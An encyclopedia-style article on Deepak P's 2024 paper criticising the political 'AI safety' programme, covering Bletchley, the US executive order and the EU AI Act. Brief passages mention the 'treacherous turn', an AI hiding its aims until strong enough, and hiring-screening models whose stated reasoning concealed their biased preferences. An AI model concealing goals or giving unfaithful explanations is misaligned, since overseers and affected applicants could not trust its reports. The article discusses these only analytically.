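# Deepak P's paper "AI safety: necessary, but insufficient and possibly problematic" (2024)

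## The paper, its author and the events it answered

"AI safety: necessary, but insufficient and possibly problematic" is a short paper by Deepak P, a computer scientist at Queen's University Belfast. It is about the programme that governments and technology companies began to promote as "AI safety" in late 2023. Deepak P agrees that AI should be safe, but he argues that these governments and companies use the word for visible failures and attacks and leave out the harm a system can do while working as its owners intend, such as by underpaying people or discriminating against them. Labelling such a system "safe" could then make it look respectable, an effect he calls a veneer of safety.

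Researchers had already used the term "AI safety" for years to describe their work on preventing accidents, misuse and loss of control over AI systems. Deepak P writes about the newer, political use, and a reader who confuses the two will mistake the paper for an attack on a research field that it hardly mentions.

The paper is an essay with no dataset or experiment. Deepak P examines what policy statements have in common and reasons about where they lead, so the strength of his argument depends on whether he reads them fairly and whether the consequence he fears is likely.

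### Two versions and an earlier article

The journal *AI & Society* published the paper in 2024 and later included it in a print issue. The computer-science bibliography DBLP lists it in *AI & Society, Volume 40* (2025), on pages 1143 to 1145 of the February 2025 issue, alongside other pieces of two or three pages with titles such as "Nationalize AI!". In March 2024 Deepak P posted what the arXiv entry describes as an expanded version on that preprint server. This account follows the expanded version.

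Deepak P had already made the argument to general readers in *AI safety*, a Policy Circle article he wrote after OpenAI dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023. The article outlines much of the later paper. He used an invented ride-hailing app to show how a service can be harmless to its passengers but bad for its drivers. He also warned that standards addressing only "manifest harm", meaning harm that is plain to see, could endorse exploitative or unfair systems as safe.

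Deepak P's technical research is on fairness in machine learning, and part of it concerns clustering, the sorting of records into groups without labelled examples. A program that clusters people by income or skills may also split them by sex or ethnicity, even if it was not designed to. In *Fairness in Clustering with Multiple Sensitive Attributes* (2019), he, Savitha Sam Abraham and Sowmya S. Sundaram proposed FairKM, a method that handles several such attributes at once. An ordinary clustering algorithm tries to make the members of each group as alike as possible. FairKM balances that aim against a penalty for groups whose make-up differs from that of the whole dataset, which gives up some clustering quality in exchange for fairness. In *Whither Fair Clustering?* (2020), he urged researchers to take the subject in more varied and interdisciplinary directions. The paper's references include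 work on clustering algorithms and Ronald Dworkin's *Sovereign Virtue*, a work of political philosophy about equality.

His other particular interest is the political economy of AI, according to his profile at The Conversation, where he uses the name Deepak Padmanabhan and describes himself as a specialist in AI ethics. The paper draws on both interests. A clustering program that separates job applicants by ethnicity has found the groups that its objective rewards. It has not malfunctioned or been attacked, so it would pass a test for breakdowns.

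### The autumn of 2023

Deepak P responds to announcements made within about six weeks. On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI. On 1 and 2 November, the British government held its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed on a common statement with the European Union. The statement, published by the UK government as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), concentrates on "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models.

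A ministerial statement of 9 November, UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), sets out what else the organisers had secured. Participants agreed that frontier models should be tested for safety before and after release. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio would lead a "State of the Science" report on the capabilities and risks of such models. Seven AI developers had published their safety policies. Britain had launched an AI Safety Institute to build the state's capacity for testing and research, and South Korea and France had agreed to host the next meetings. The United States set up its own institute that month, with a consortium attached. In December the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body, met in New Delhi, and its members issued a declaration that Deepak P adds to the list.

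Deepak P argues that governments and corporations led these events and that scholars had only a limited part. The guest list at Bletchley complicates this claim. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the list of confirmed attendees, includes 46 bodies from academia and civil society and 40 from industry. Among the 46 are critics from the AI Now Institute, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League, which all work on the social harms of AI already in use. But they had no share in the commitment with the most practical content. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement from the second day, names ten national governments, the European Union and ten companies (counting Google and Google DeepMind separately), but no university or charity. Deepak P's claim therefore describes who made the commitments more accurately than who attended.

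He contrasts this programme with about a decade of academic work on AI and the social good, pointing to journals and to the conferences FAccT (fairness, accountability and transparency), AIES (AI, ethics and society) and EAAMO (equity and access in algorithms). FAccT and AIES both date from 2018, according to Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), so a full decade must include earlier papers and workshops. Still, the contrast is real, because researchers had organised a large body of work around aims such as fairness and accountability, but governments chose the word "safety" when they took up the subject in earnest.

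### AI ethics and AI safety as research fields

The conferences on Deepak P's list belong to what researchers usually call AI ethics, the study of fairness, accountability, transparency and the social effects of AI systems in use. AI safety, as a research field, is the study of how to prevent accidents, misuse, loss of control and misalignment, which is a mismatch between what a system does and what people intend or value. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024), Olle Häggström, a mathematician who places himself mainly on the safety side, calls the difference mostly one of emphasis. He assigns AI ethics the problems of present technology, including bias, deepfakes, privacy, intellectual property and energy use. He assigns AI safety the question of what happens once AI can rival humanity for control, above all the risk that it might wipe people out.

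Many safety researchers would find that definition too narrow. Kasirzadeh (2025), in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, objects that a fixation on extinction sidelines the safety engineers who already work on more ordinary failures. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh instead distinguish AI safety from AI ethics by outlook. They say AI ethics has long dealt with injustice and tangible harm, while AI safety mostly tries to anticipate risks that grow with a system's capabilities. They also find common ground between the two fields, notably a concern with transparency and weak governance.

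*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) points out that the boundaries of a discipline help determine which researchers count as experts and take part in public and political debate. When a government names its new body an AI Safety Institute, it has already partly chosen which experts to consult.

Deepak P says almost nothing about the older field of AI safety, although Kasirzadeh refers to 383 peer-reviewed papers on the subject up to 1 November 2023, the day the Bletchley summit opened. The omission may be partly because the field is harder to see from a list of venues. It has no peer-reviewed conference exclusively its own, as Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh point out, and much of its newest work appears as preprints and blog posts. Deepak P does not discuss extinction risk either. These are real gaps in a paper with "AI safety" in its title, but his argument is about a policy programme and what it might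 be used to excuse, and it requires no view on whether advanced AI could kill everyone.

Deepak P's silence also keeps him out of the quarrel between AI ethics and AI safety, which was loud at the time. Häggström traces the hostility to competition for attention and money, and says most of the calls for the other side to step back came from AI ethics. He doubts that AI safety has actually taken attention or money from AI ethics. He cites an early study which found that AI ethics gained attention and resources during 2023, after warnings of extinction had filled the news, though too much else happened that year to establish the cause. He also cites an experiment in which people who had first read about AI safety concerns showed more support for tackling the problems of AI ethics. Häggström himself says that neither result is conclusive. Even if both hold up, they answer only part of Deepak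 P's worry, because public interest in fairness could rise while regulators went on certifying unfair systems as safe.

### Others who had made related complaints

Before Deepak P, Lazar and Nelson (2023) had found the official idea of safety too narrow. Their article, *AI safety on whose terms?*, appeared in *Science* in July, more than three months before the Bletchley summit. Seth Lazar is a philosopher at the Australian National University, and Alondra Nelson had been acting director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. They noted that big AI companies were reportedly funding safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harm from existing products, and that Britain had just put £100 million into a taskforce on foundation models. They argued that the prevailing technical agenda could not answer the critical questions, and that only a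 "sociotechnical" approach could, because it studies an AI system together with the institutions and people around it.

Lazar and Nelson wanted to broaden AI safety, and Lazar later pursued that aim by helping to organise a meeting at Stanford on 16 and 17 November 2023. According to Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024), the meeting brought safety researchers together with researchers on fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics.

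Brian Chen, policy director of the research institute Data & Society, was more suspicious of the word "safety" itself. In *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”*, published on 15 November, Chen (2023) granted that politicians had good reason to like the word, since "safe AI" let them group people worried about extinction with people worried about discrimination. His objection drew on the political scientist Naomi Murakawa's account of how the Truman administration had framed the protection of Black Americans from white mobs as a right to safety from "lawless violence". The phrase implied that lawful violence was acceptable. Reformers ended up arguing about whether the police had followed procedure, and the effort went into modernising police forces and led to more prisons.

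Chen feared the same course for AI. Campaigners who object to data extraction or the weakening of workers would be offered only audits, evaluations and reporting requirements. The analogy is suggestive but not conclusive, since policing is a state power and most AI systems are commercial products. Chen also did not show that an audit regime must crowd out stronger measures. But the mechanism he described is close to Deepak P's veneer, because when officials define the unsafe version of a practice, they give the rest of it a kind of approval.

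A week later, AlgoSoc made a similar charge under a blunter name in *‘Safety Washing’ at the AI Safety Summit* (2023). Deepak P considered the term "AI safety" too narrow, but others thought it was becoming too broad. In Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*, published in the same month as Deepak P's preprint, one critic guessed that a faction was broadening every term for efforts against extinction to stop those efforts.

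Deepak P's own contribution is his stress on whether people can see a harm. Disputes about AI risk usually divide present harm from future harm, or technical problems from social ones. In the Policy Circle article, he put the summit's worries about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation in the same class as Vice President Kamala Harris's examples of patients and defendants harmed by faulty AI. The summit's dangers were mostly still to come and Harris's had already happened, but all of them are manifest. The harm to a driver who loses work because of a rating system that nobody outside the company can inspect is not.

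The older safety field fits less neatly. One danger Häggström describes is the "treacherous turn", in which an AI system hides its real aims until it is strong enough to act on them. Researchers who study that possibility are also looking for something hidden, but in the system's goals rather than in the business that runs it.

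## What the paper takes "AI safety" to mean and which harms that leaves out

Deepak P does not set out his argument in steps, but the paper supports a reconstruction in six:

1. In ordinary use, something operates safely when nothing unexpected or undesirable visibly happens.
2. The governments and companies that promote "AI safety" use the word in roughly this sense.
3. An AI system can do serious harm that nobody sees, without malfunctioning and without anyone attacking it.
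4. People can detect such harm only through some form of transparency about the system.
5. The AI safety programmes do not demand that transparency.
6. A system that does hidden harm can therefore count as safe, and its developer has a reason to keep it opaque.

Whether steps 2 and 5 are correct depends on the policy documents. The other steps are open to argument, and step 4 can also be tested by experiment.

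The argument depends heavily on the word "visibly" in step 1, which is not obviously part of what people mean by safety. A house with a carbon monoxide leak is unsafe even if nobody can see or smell the gas. Deepak P's examples of safety in the Policy Circle article include a bank account protected from fraud and a toy without choking hazards, and people can easily overlook both dangers. Step 1 works better as the weaker claim that testers and regulators mostly act on failures they can observe, which is all Deepak P's argument needs.

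### From software bugs to undesirable decisions

The narrowest meaning of "safety" that Deepak P considers is quality control, in which programmers test software and fix bugs until it works as intended. He finds it somewhat naive to present this as a new idea, because software developers already understand this duty well.

A stronger reading of "AI safety" also covers malicious actors. A program that works well in normal use may still misbehave when a hacker manipulates it, so developers use red teaming, in which a team attacks the system before release to find its weaknesses. Developers use both quality control and red teaming to find unexpected operation, meaning behavior they did not intend.

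Deepak P then turns to undesirable operation, which can include behaviour that the makers intended or never thought about. This category is broad because AI systems already help decide who receives welfare, credit, medical care or police attention. Visibility matters most to his argument here, because an undesirable decision counts against a system only if somebody can tell that the system made it for a bad reason.

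### The rejected job applicant

Deepak P's main example is a person whose job application an AI system rejects for reasons that correlate with gender or race. By current public standards, the rejection plainly wrongs her. He doubts that quality control would catch the problem, since the developers may never have asked for a check on such correlations. Nobody has broken into the system either. The applicant would have to complain and would usually bear the burden of proof, but she has no proof if the rejection comes without reasons.

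For example, suppose that 100 men and 100 women apply, and the system selects 30 of the men and 18 of the women for interviews. The women's selection rate is 0.6 times the men's. The company measures accuracy by how often the system's choices match those of its past recruiters, who preferred men, so the system scores well because it reproduces their preference. A red team tries to steal applicants' data and to get a fake résumé accepted, and fails at both. The system passes its accuracy and security tests, and each of the 82 rejected women knows only that she did not get an interview.

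Whether this is a malfunction depends on what the company asked for. If its requirements included a ratio of at least 0.9, then 0.6 would be a bug that ordinary testing would find. A 2023 Ada Lovelace Institute report, cited in Fearnley and Habli's *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (2025), does list discriminatory hiring algorithms as accidental harm from system failure, alongside self-driving car crashes. Deepak P's example therefore shows that quality control misses whatever the requirements leave out, rather than that it cannot deal with discrimination.

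### What transparency would reveal

Deepak P distinguishes three things a developer could disclose: the source code and training data, the objectives built into the system, and the reasons for each decision. An investigator would learn something different about the hypothetical hiring system from each.

An outside expert with the training data could find the recruiters' past decisions and measure the disparity in them, but might find nothing wrong in the code alone. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reviews earlier research that found hiring tools can disadvantage a group even when developers leave protected characteristics out of the inputs. The name of a college or a gap in employment can stand in for those characteristics.

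An informed reader would learn more from the objective, which would show that the system predicts whom the past recruiters would have chosen. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case in health care, where a model for allocating care to high-risk patients used the cost of a patient's care as a proxy for how ill the patient was. Black patients in the United States spend far less on health care than others with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. Its developers had worried about bias but still missed this. Anyone who knew both the objective and the difference in spending could have predicted the result.

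Deepak P relies most on explanations of individual decisions, because one that cited factors correlated with gender would give the applicant her proof. But this works only if the explanation gives the real reasons for the decision. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, had language models screen résumés under instructions not to discriminate. The models showed little bias in simple tests. Once the researchers added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12% between groups. The models favoured Black over White candidates and women over men, which is the opposite of the bias in the invented example. Their written reasoning gave neutral-sounding justifications that did not reveal the preference.

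### An audit that needs no explanation

Karvonen and Marks found these preferences by comparing decisions on résumés that differed only in signals of race or gender. This method is older than language models and doesn't require decision-makers to explain their choices. Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers otherwise identical résumés under different names, and those with White-sounding names received 50% more callbacks.

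Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search. A language model reads a small sample of applications and proposes factors that might sway the decision. The program then writes two versions of each application, one that strengthens the factor and one that weakens or removes it, and counts how often the decision flips in each direction. It flags a factor if significantly more decisions flip in one direction than the other and the model under test cites the factor as a reason in at most 30% of the flipped cases. Across seven models and three tasks (hiring, loans and university admissions), the program found effects of gender, race and religion, as well as effects that earlier researchers had not looked for, such as that of the formality of an applicant's writing. One model approved loans to applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points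 more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped.

Step 4 of the argument is therefore too strong. An auditor with a list of the 200 invented applicants and their results could calculate the ratio of 0.6 without seeing the code, the objective or any explanations. But in a group this small, chance alone would produce a gap this large roughly one time in twenty, and the men might have been better qualified. A larger sample would deal with the first problem, and paired résumés would deal with the second.

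The auditor does need access, either to the results broken down by gender or to the system, to run test applications. A rejected applicant has neither. Lawmakers can require such an audit, as New York City does for automated hiring tools under Local Law 144, which *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites as a reason for testing them. Deepak P's argument still holds if step 4 is changed to a claim about access, that discrimination of this kind is likely to stay hidden unless somebody has both the duty and the means to look for it.

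### The incentive to stay opaque

Deepak P also thinks that a safety programme that leaves out transparency gives developers a reason to avoid being transparent. Two companies' products might pass the same tests and earn the same "safe" label, while only one company publishes its code, objectives and reasons. That company pays for the extra work and risks embarrassment when the public examines what it has published. If the label is worth the same to both, the other company gets the same benefit without the expense or the risk.

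The logic is sound but incomplete. Deepak P does not estimate the costs, or consider customers who would pay more for a system they could inspect and courts that might hold secrecy against a company. In the Policy Circle article, he adds a competitive motive, suggesting that large technology companies could use "Safe AI" labels to gain an advantage while smaller firms struggle to meet the standards.

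Disclosure can also fail in ways that he does not discuss. Kroll and colleagues warn that a mass of irrelevant or incorrect documents can be worse than none, and that organisations sometimes produce paperwork to look compliant without changing anything. They prefer traceability, which means keeping records that connect a system's design and behaviour to the requirements and decisions behind them. For the hiring system, such records would show who chose to imitate the past recruiters and who approved that choice, which would be more useful to an investigator than the code.

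### The ride-hailing app

In the Policy Circle article, Deepak P invents a ride-hailing app called Suber. When Amir, a passenger, orders a ride, an algorithm picks the driver with the best reliability rating. Amir arrives without trouble and has no reason to think the service unsafe. Ravi, the driver who gets the job, gives up a significant part of his earnings to the app although he does most of the work. Alex, another driver, loses the job because he has a low rating, which is due to circumstances beyond his control. The app also watches the drivers and pressures them to perform.

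This is structural harm, which follows from how a system and the institutions around it distribute money, power or opportunity. Deepak P tends to treat structural harm and hidden harm together, but his two drivers show that one can occur without the other. Alex, like the job applicant, may not know why the algorithm passed him over, and an explanation could help him challenge his rating. Ravi may know exactly how much the app takes, and he would be no better paid if Suber published its code and announced that its objective was profit.

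So the paper makes two complaints that call for different remedies. Audits and explanations can expose discrimination that nobody has noticed. But a safety programme that met all of Deepak P's demands for transparency would not improve Ravi's situation, because he needs bargaining power, a competing app or a law on pay.

### "Necessary", and the problem of misalignment

Deepak P calls AI safety necessary in the paper's title, but he asserts this more than he argues for it. He remarks that everyone would like AI to be safe, and in the Policy Circle article he calls the AI safety movement a necessary foundation for discussion. It is easy to argue for safe systems, since a fair hiring program is of little use if it crashes or an intruder can rewrite its rankings, but this argument does not show that the world needed a new political programme. Deepak P describes quality control as well understood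 and cybersecurity as already a busy field, so he could have concluded that governments were repackaging existing work.

A more serious difficulty is that Deepak P calls the hiring example a harm of misalignment, although alignment is a central concern of AI safety research. He uses the term because the system has not absorbed the public consensus on ethics, and he cites a survey of alignment research in support. In that survey, *AI Alignment*, Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2023) name robustness, interpretability, controllability and ethicality as the field's four objectives. They list biases and inequalities among the risks of AI and note that language models show bias about gender, sexual identity and immigrant status. Interpretability, the effort to understand how a model reaches its outputs, is close to the visibility that Deepak P finds missing.

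Safety researchers have also worked on the example he uses. Karvonen and Marks, the latter at the AI company Anthropic, then reduced the hiring bias they had found. They recorded a model's internal activity for inputs that differed by race or gender and used the average difference to locate a "direction" that represented the attribute. They then shifted the activity for each new résumé to a neutral midpoint along that direction. This brought the bias below 2.5% in every case and usually below 1%, with little loss in the models' general performance.

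The gap that Deepak P describes therefore exists only if "AI safety" has the narrow policy meaning. Some institutions do use the term that way. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) find that the safety frameworks of leading AI developers concentrate on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and that most, except NVIDIA's and Cohere's, set no threshold at which discrimination would require action. However, these frameworks omit discrimination for a different reason from the one Deepak P gives. They cover loss of control even though an AI system that hid its intentions would be very hard to see, so the companies seem to select harms more by type and severity than by visibility.

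Misalignment is also an awkward description of the ride-hailing app, which does what its owner wants. The app is misaligned only if the values of drivers or the wider public also count. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that misalignment does not cover every risk from AI and that misuse and negligence also contribute.

### How much should "safety" cover?

If the problem is that "AI safety" is defined too narrowly, one remedy is to define it more broadly. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini propose that research belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. Work on biased hiring and economic harm would then qualify. They reject two narrower definitions, one limited to catastrophes from future systems and the other to the methods of safety engineering, partly because, they argue, the same causes produce small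 and large harms. For example, a language model can produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because its training text contained both.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini also argue that a field organised around harm reduction would reduce harm more effectively, because it would judge each project on its merits. This is close to true by definition, but they offer no evidence that real institutions that adopted the broad name would allocate money and attention that way. Their definition also would not cover everything that concerns Deepak P, since they accept that questions of power and legitimacy often do not fit the language of harm. Research on how to stop Ravi's pay from falling would count as safety research, but the question of whether Suber should have the right to set his pay on its own might not.

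Fearnley and Habli, of the University of York, think that much of the broadening has already happened. They start from safety science, the study of accidents in fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where a system is safe if it poses no unacceptable risk to health, property or the environment. They show how writers on AI have extended the word to systemic injustice, existential risk and emotional wellbeing. Psychologists call this "concept creep". Fearnley and Habli's examples include biased hiring, and some of their evidence comes from the British programme that Deepak P criticises. A discussion paper for the Bletchley summit covered bias, fairness and disruption to labour markets, and the AI Safety Institute listed systemic discrimination as relevant to safety.

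This weakens step 2 of his argument, but Deepak P anticipated part of the objection. He concedes that the documents mention social harm but objects that their practical proposals do little about it. The British expansion also proved reversible. In February 2025 the government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute and stressed that it would not focus on bias (Fortune, 2025). The minister's written statement assigned bias and discrimination to other parts of his department (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

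Fearnley and Habli decline to say whether the expansion is progress. A broad concept encourages developers to consider more ways a system can hurt people, but it can also overload the people responsible for safety and leave the word without a definite meaning.

Kroll and colleagues would go further, because they treat safety as a property of the whole arrangement of software, people, organisations and incentives. They argue that accidents can happen even when every part works as intended, and cite the Chernobyl disaster. They consider tests of a model's accuracy, bias or resistance to attack necessary but insufficient to establish that the whole system is safe. Deepak P's title uses similar wording, but he means that safety is insufficient for the good of society. Kroll and colleagues' approach also has a gap, because safety engineers must first decide which losses to prevent. If nobody lists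 drivers' lost income, even a thorough analysis of Suber could ignore it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of AI for more than a decade, objects to broad definitions of "AI safety". He told Semafor that preventing AI from killing everyone and making banks' AI systems lend fairly are different projects and need different names. Alondra Nelson replied in the same article that researchers and company trust-and-safety teams had always used "safety" broadly, and that Britain had tried to narrow its meaning. Her account of the term's history conflicts with Fearnley and Habli's mainly because they start from safety engineering and she starts from academic research on algorithmic systems.

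Yudkowsky's proposal is more compatible with Deepak P's argument than it might seem. If everyone understood "safe" to mean only that a system would not cause a catastrophe, the label would do little for the reputation of an unfair hiring program. But the public also knows the word's ordinary meaning. Fearnley and Habli want developers to state which harms they have considered and for whom they have reduced them. Developers would do this in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The company with the hypothetical hiring system would then have to report the ratio of 0.6 or admit that it had never checked.

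## What policy documents show about the paper's claims

The "digital footprint" of AI safety mentioned in Deepak P's abstract consists of about a dozen official texts, web pages and news reports, including the founding paper of the British AI Safety Institute, the New Delhi declaration and a European Parliament press release. The phrase suggests a systematic survey of what governments had put online, but Deepak P does not explain how he chose these sources or what he left out.

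A selection like this can show what a government promised, but not how common an idea was across the whole programme or what officials later did. It is especially weak support for claims that something is missing, because a single overlooked section can disprove them. Deepak P makes two such claims when he finds hardly any mention of making AI more visible and "hardly any visible effort" to act on social harm.

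Deepak P also stretches some of the evidence he does have. He relies on the titles of two of the American institute's working groups to connect it with red teaming. He connects the British programme with quality control by quoting ministers' complaint that there is "no common standard in quality or consistency", but they were referring to the safety research that AI developers do on their own systems, not to software testing.

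### Social harm in the operational plans

Deepak P accepts that the policy documents mention social values but says their practical proposals do little about them. He quotes a minister's warning about unaccountable power in the hands of a few, from the foreword to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). The plans later in that document are evidence against his claim. The government made "societal impacts" one of four priorities for early evaluations, alongside criminal or military misuse, the security of AI systems and loss of control. This priority covered privacy, biased outputs and systemic discrimination, and the government expected some of the work to use incident reports from systems already in use. It also suggested research on finding bias in training data and a process through which academics and the public could report harm. Early in 2024 the AI Safety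 Institute announced that Chris Summerfield, a neuroscientist at Oxford, would lead its work on societal impacts.

These plans were tentative, with many uses of "may" and "likely". The institute would focus mainly on the most advanced AI and consider a narrower system only if the potential for harm was high, so an ordinary hiring program might not have qualified. But Deepak P complained that nobody had charted a path, and ministers had at least outlined one.

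The New Delhi declaration fits his description better. In GPAI's *2023 Ministerial Declaration* (2023), ministers affirmed human rights, dignity and privacy, and listed unemployment and "lack of transparency and fairness" among their concerns. Their more concrete commitments were to support joint projects, widen access to computing power and data, and make sustainable agriculture a new priority. They proposed no specific measure against discrimination, but they proposed no red teaming or safety tests either, and used "safe" and "safety" once each. The declaration is vague about both safety and social good, so it is poor evidence that governments favoured one over the other.

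The American order is the most serious problem for Deepak P's argument. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), has separate sections on workers and civil rights. President Biden gave the Secretary of Labor a year to publish guidance for federal contractors on avoiding discrimination when they use AI to hire, which is the situation in Deepak P's main example. The Attorney General had a year to report on AI in criminal justice, including predictive policing, another of his examples. The Secretary of Agriculture had to advise state officials on letting people appeal to a human being when a program denied them benefits, and on making the logic behind such decisions open to audit.

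Biden asked for best practices for employers covering pay, job quality and the collection of data about their staff. He also wanted guidance reminding employers who monitor workers with AI that they must still pay for all hours worked. He called for minimum practices for the government's own AI, including checking for discrimination, telling people that AI was in use and offering remedies for adverse decisions.

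Deepak P could answer that Biden put all this under headings such as "Advancing Equity and Civil Rights" and kept "safety and security" for a separate section. That supports his view that officials used "safety" narrowly, but it also shows that a policy can do so and still include other aims.

Deepak P could give a better answer by pointing out that the sections of Biden's executive order differ in legal force. The order required developers of the largest models to report to the government, but only encouraged housing and consumer-finance regulators to consider using their powers against bias. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, classifies the order as applying mainly to government and not to the private sector. The order imposed no new duties on private employers without federal contracts, although existing discrimination law still applied to them.

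### What developers had to disclose

Deepak P says that transparency under the order meant sharing safety results with the government, not the public. He cites a BBC report, and the order's text supports his claim for private developers. The reporting duty applied to companies that used more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model, or more than 10^23 for a model trained mainly on biological sequences, so the maker of an ordinary résumé-screening program would have had nothing to report. Companies covered by the duty had to describe their training plans, how they protected the model's weights (the numbers that determine its outputs), and the results of red teaming. Until the government issued guidance, those results had to include tests related to biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, attempts to influence events, and self-replication.

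The order did include other openness measures, mostly about the government's own systems. Agencies had to publish lists of their uses of AI. Biden also encouraged independent regulators to consider clarifying how far companies must be able to explain their use of AI models.

Deepak P calls disclosure to the government inadequate for finding misalignment, by which he means cases like the discriminatory hiring system. This judgment is too hasty, because an auditor who can run test applications can find discrimination that the public cannot see. Biden's definition of red teaming included searching for "harmful or discriminatory outputs". The lack of a compulsory test for discrimination was a bigger weakness than the choice of who received the results.

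### The European AI Act

Deepak P's documentary case is least convincing on Europe. He observes that "safety" in the European Commission's draft AI Act of April 2021 usually meant the safety of people and appeared beside health and fundamental rights. He then quotes the Parliament's press release of December 2023, which announced a deal to ensure that AI "is safe, respects fundamental rights and democracy". From this he concludes that the safety of people had become secondary to the safety of AI.

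But he is comparing a long legal text with one sentence for journalists, and even that sentence mentions fundamental rights. The Commission had already used similar wording in the explanatory memorandum to the 2021 draft, where it listed among its objectives that AI systems on the European market should be "safe and respect existing law on fundamental rights". Elsewhere in the paper, Deepak P contrasts the Act with the safety programme because the Act predates it and sorts AI by level of risk.

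A better test is to compare the draft with the law the EU adopted in 2024. Both use the category "high-risk" for systems whose providers must meet requirements on data, documentation, human oversight and other matters.

| Subject | Draft of 2021 | Adopted Act | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting health, safety and fundamental rights as a stated purpose | In the preamble | In Article 1 | 2 February 2025 |
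| AI for hiring and managing workers | High-risk | High-risk, with decisions about the terms of work added | 2 December 2027 |
| AI that predicts whether a person will commit a crime | High-risk | Banned if it relies solely on profiling or personality traits | 2 February 2025 |
| Explanation of individual decisions | No right | A right, for most high-risk uses | 2 August 2026, but with the complication described below |

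On each of these subjects, the adopted Act gives people at least as much protection as the draft. Article 1 (AGORA's *EU AI Act*, 2024) also lists democracy and the rule of law among the things to protect. The Act's definition of a "serious incident" includes a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, so an incident can be serious even if nobody is physically hurt.

Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, includes programs that filter job applications or evaluate candidates. The European Commission's *Employment* page says such systems "may perpetuate historical patterns of discrimination", as the invented hiring program did by copying past recruiters. The list also covers programs that allocate tasks based on workers' behaviour, as the ride-hailing app Suber does when it picks drivers by their ratings. Recital 57 cites effects on livelihoods and workers' rights as a reason for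 including both kinds of program.

None of this would raise the pay of Ravi, the Suber driver who loses much of his fare to the app. Zahra Yusifli, a doctoral researcher, argues that a framework built around product safety cannot deal properly with the unequal power of employers and workers, and recommends separate rules for the workplace. Her objection resembles Deepak P's concern about structural harm and has a better basis in the law's text. The Act does leave member states and trade unions free to secure better terms for workers.

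The ban on predictive policing also covers only predictions about individuals. It does not stop police from using software to forecast where crime will occur, although past arrest records can bias those forecasts too.

The right to an explanation comes closest to what Deepak P wanted. Article 86 lets a person ask the organisation that used a high-risk system to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. BEUC, a European consumer organisation, says it successfully campaigned for this right. A commentary published by AlgoSoc gives two reasons for caution about the right's practical value: it is limited to high-risk systems, and it overlaps with an existing right in data-protection law.

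The adopted Act does address concerns raised at the Bletchley summit, with new rules for general-purpose models that include adversarial testing of the most powerful ones. But lawmakers added these rules to the older protections. The European Parliament had voted for a ban on predictive policing and a right to explanation in June 2023, months before the summit, so the summit could not have prompted them.

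Lawmakers later weakened the rules for a different reason. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules for hiring and other listed uses until 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products until 2 August 2028. Lawmakers blamed late technical standards and higher compliance costs than expected. According to the law firm Cooley, the amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, less than a week before the original deadline.

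The rules will mostly not apply to systems already on the market by the new date unless their designs change significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The delay also makes it unclear whether a rejected applicant can rely on the right to an explanation before December 2027, because the right's start date remained 2 August 2026 but the rules that classify a system as high-risk do not yet apply.

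In the same amendment, lawmakers allowed more organisations to process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. That should help auditors who need results broken down by group. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent, with some conditions on providers' liability.

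### Harm outside the scope and harm with a certificate

Deepak P's most important claim is a prediction that biased policing software, discriminatory insurance pricing and low pay set by algorithms could spread under the label "safe AI". For that to happen, someone the public trusts would have to call such a system safe, and people would have to tolerate its harm partly because of the label.

The policy documents mostly support a weaker claim, that officials left certain harms to other bodies. In its introduction to the Bletchley summit, the UK government said it did not wish to minimise bias, discrimination or mass automation, but thought existing international and domestic processes could deal with them better. An AI system could therefore be called "safe" without having been checked for those harms. Because the word is so broad, the public may read more into it than officials meant.

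Ministers wrote in the British institute's founding paper that its evaluations would not designate any system as "safe" and were not a pass-or-fail test, and that the institute would not be responsible for release decisions. Deepak P cites the founding paper but does not mention this disclaimer. The disclaimer counts directly against the idea that the institute would issue the label he feared, but a company could still advertise that the institute had tested its model, and some customers might take that as approval.

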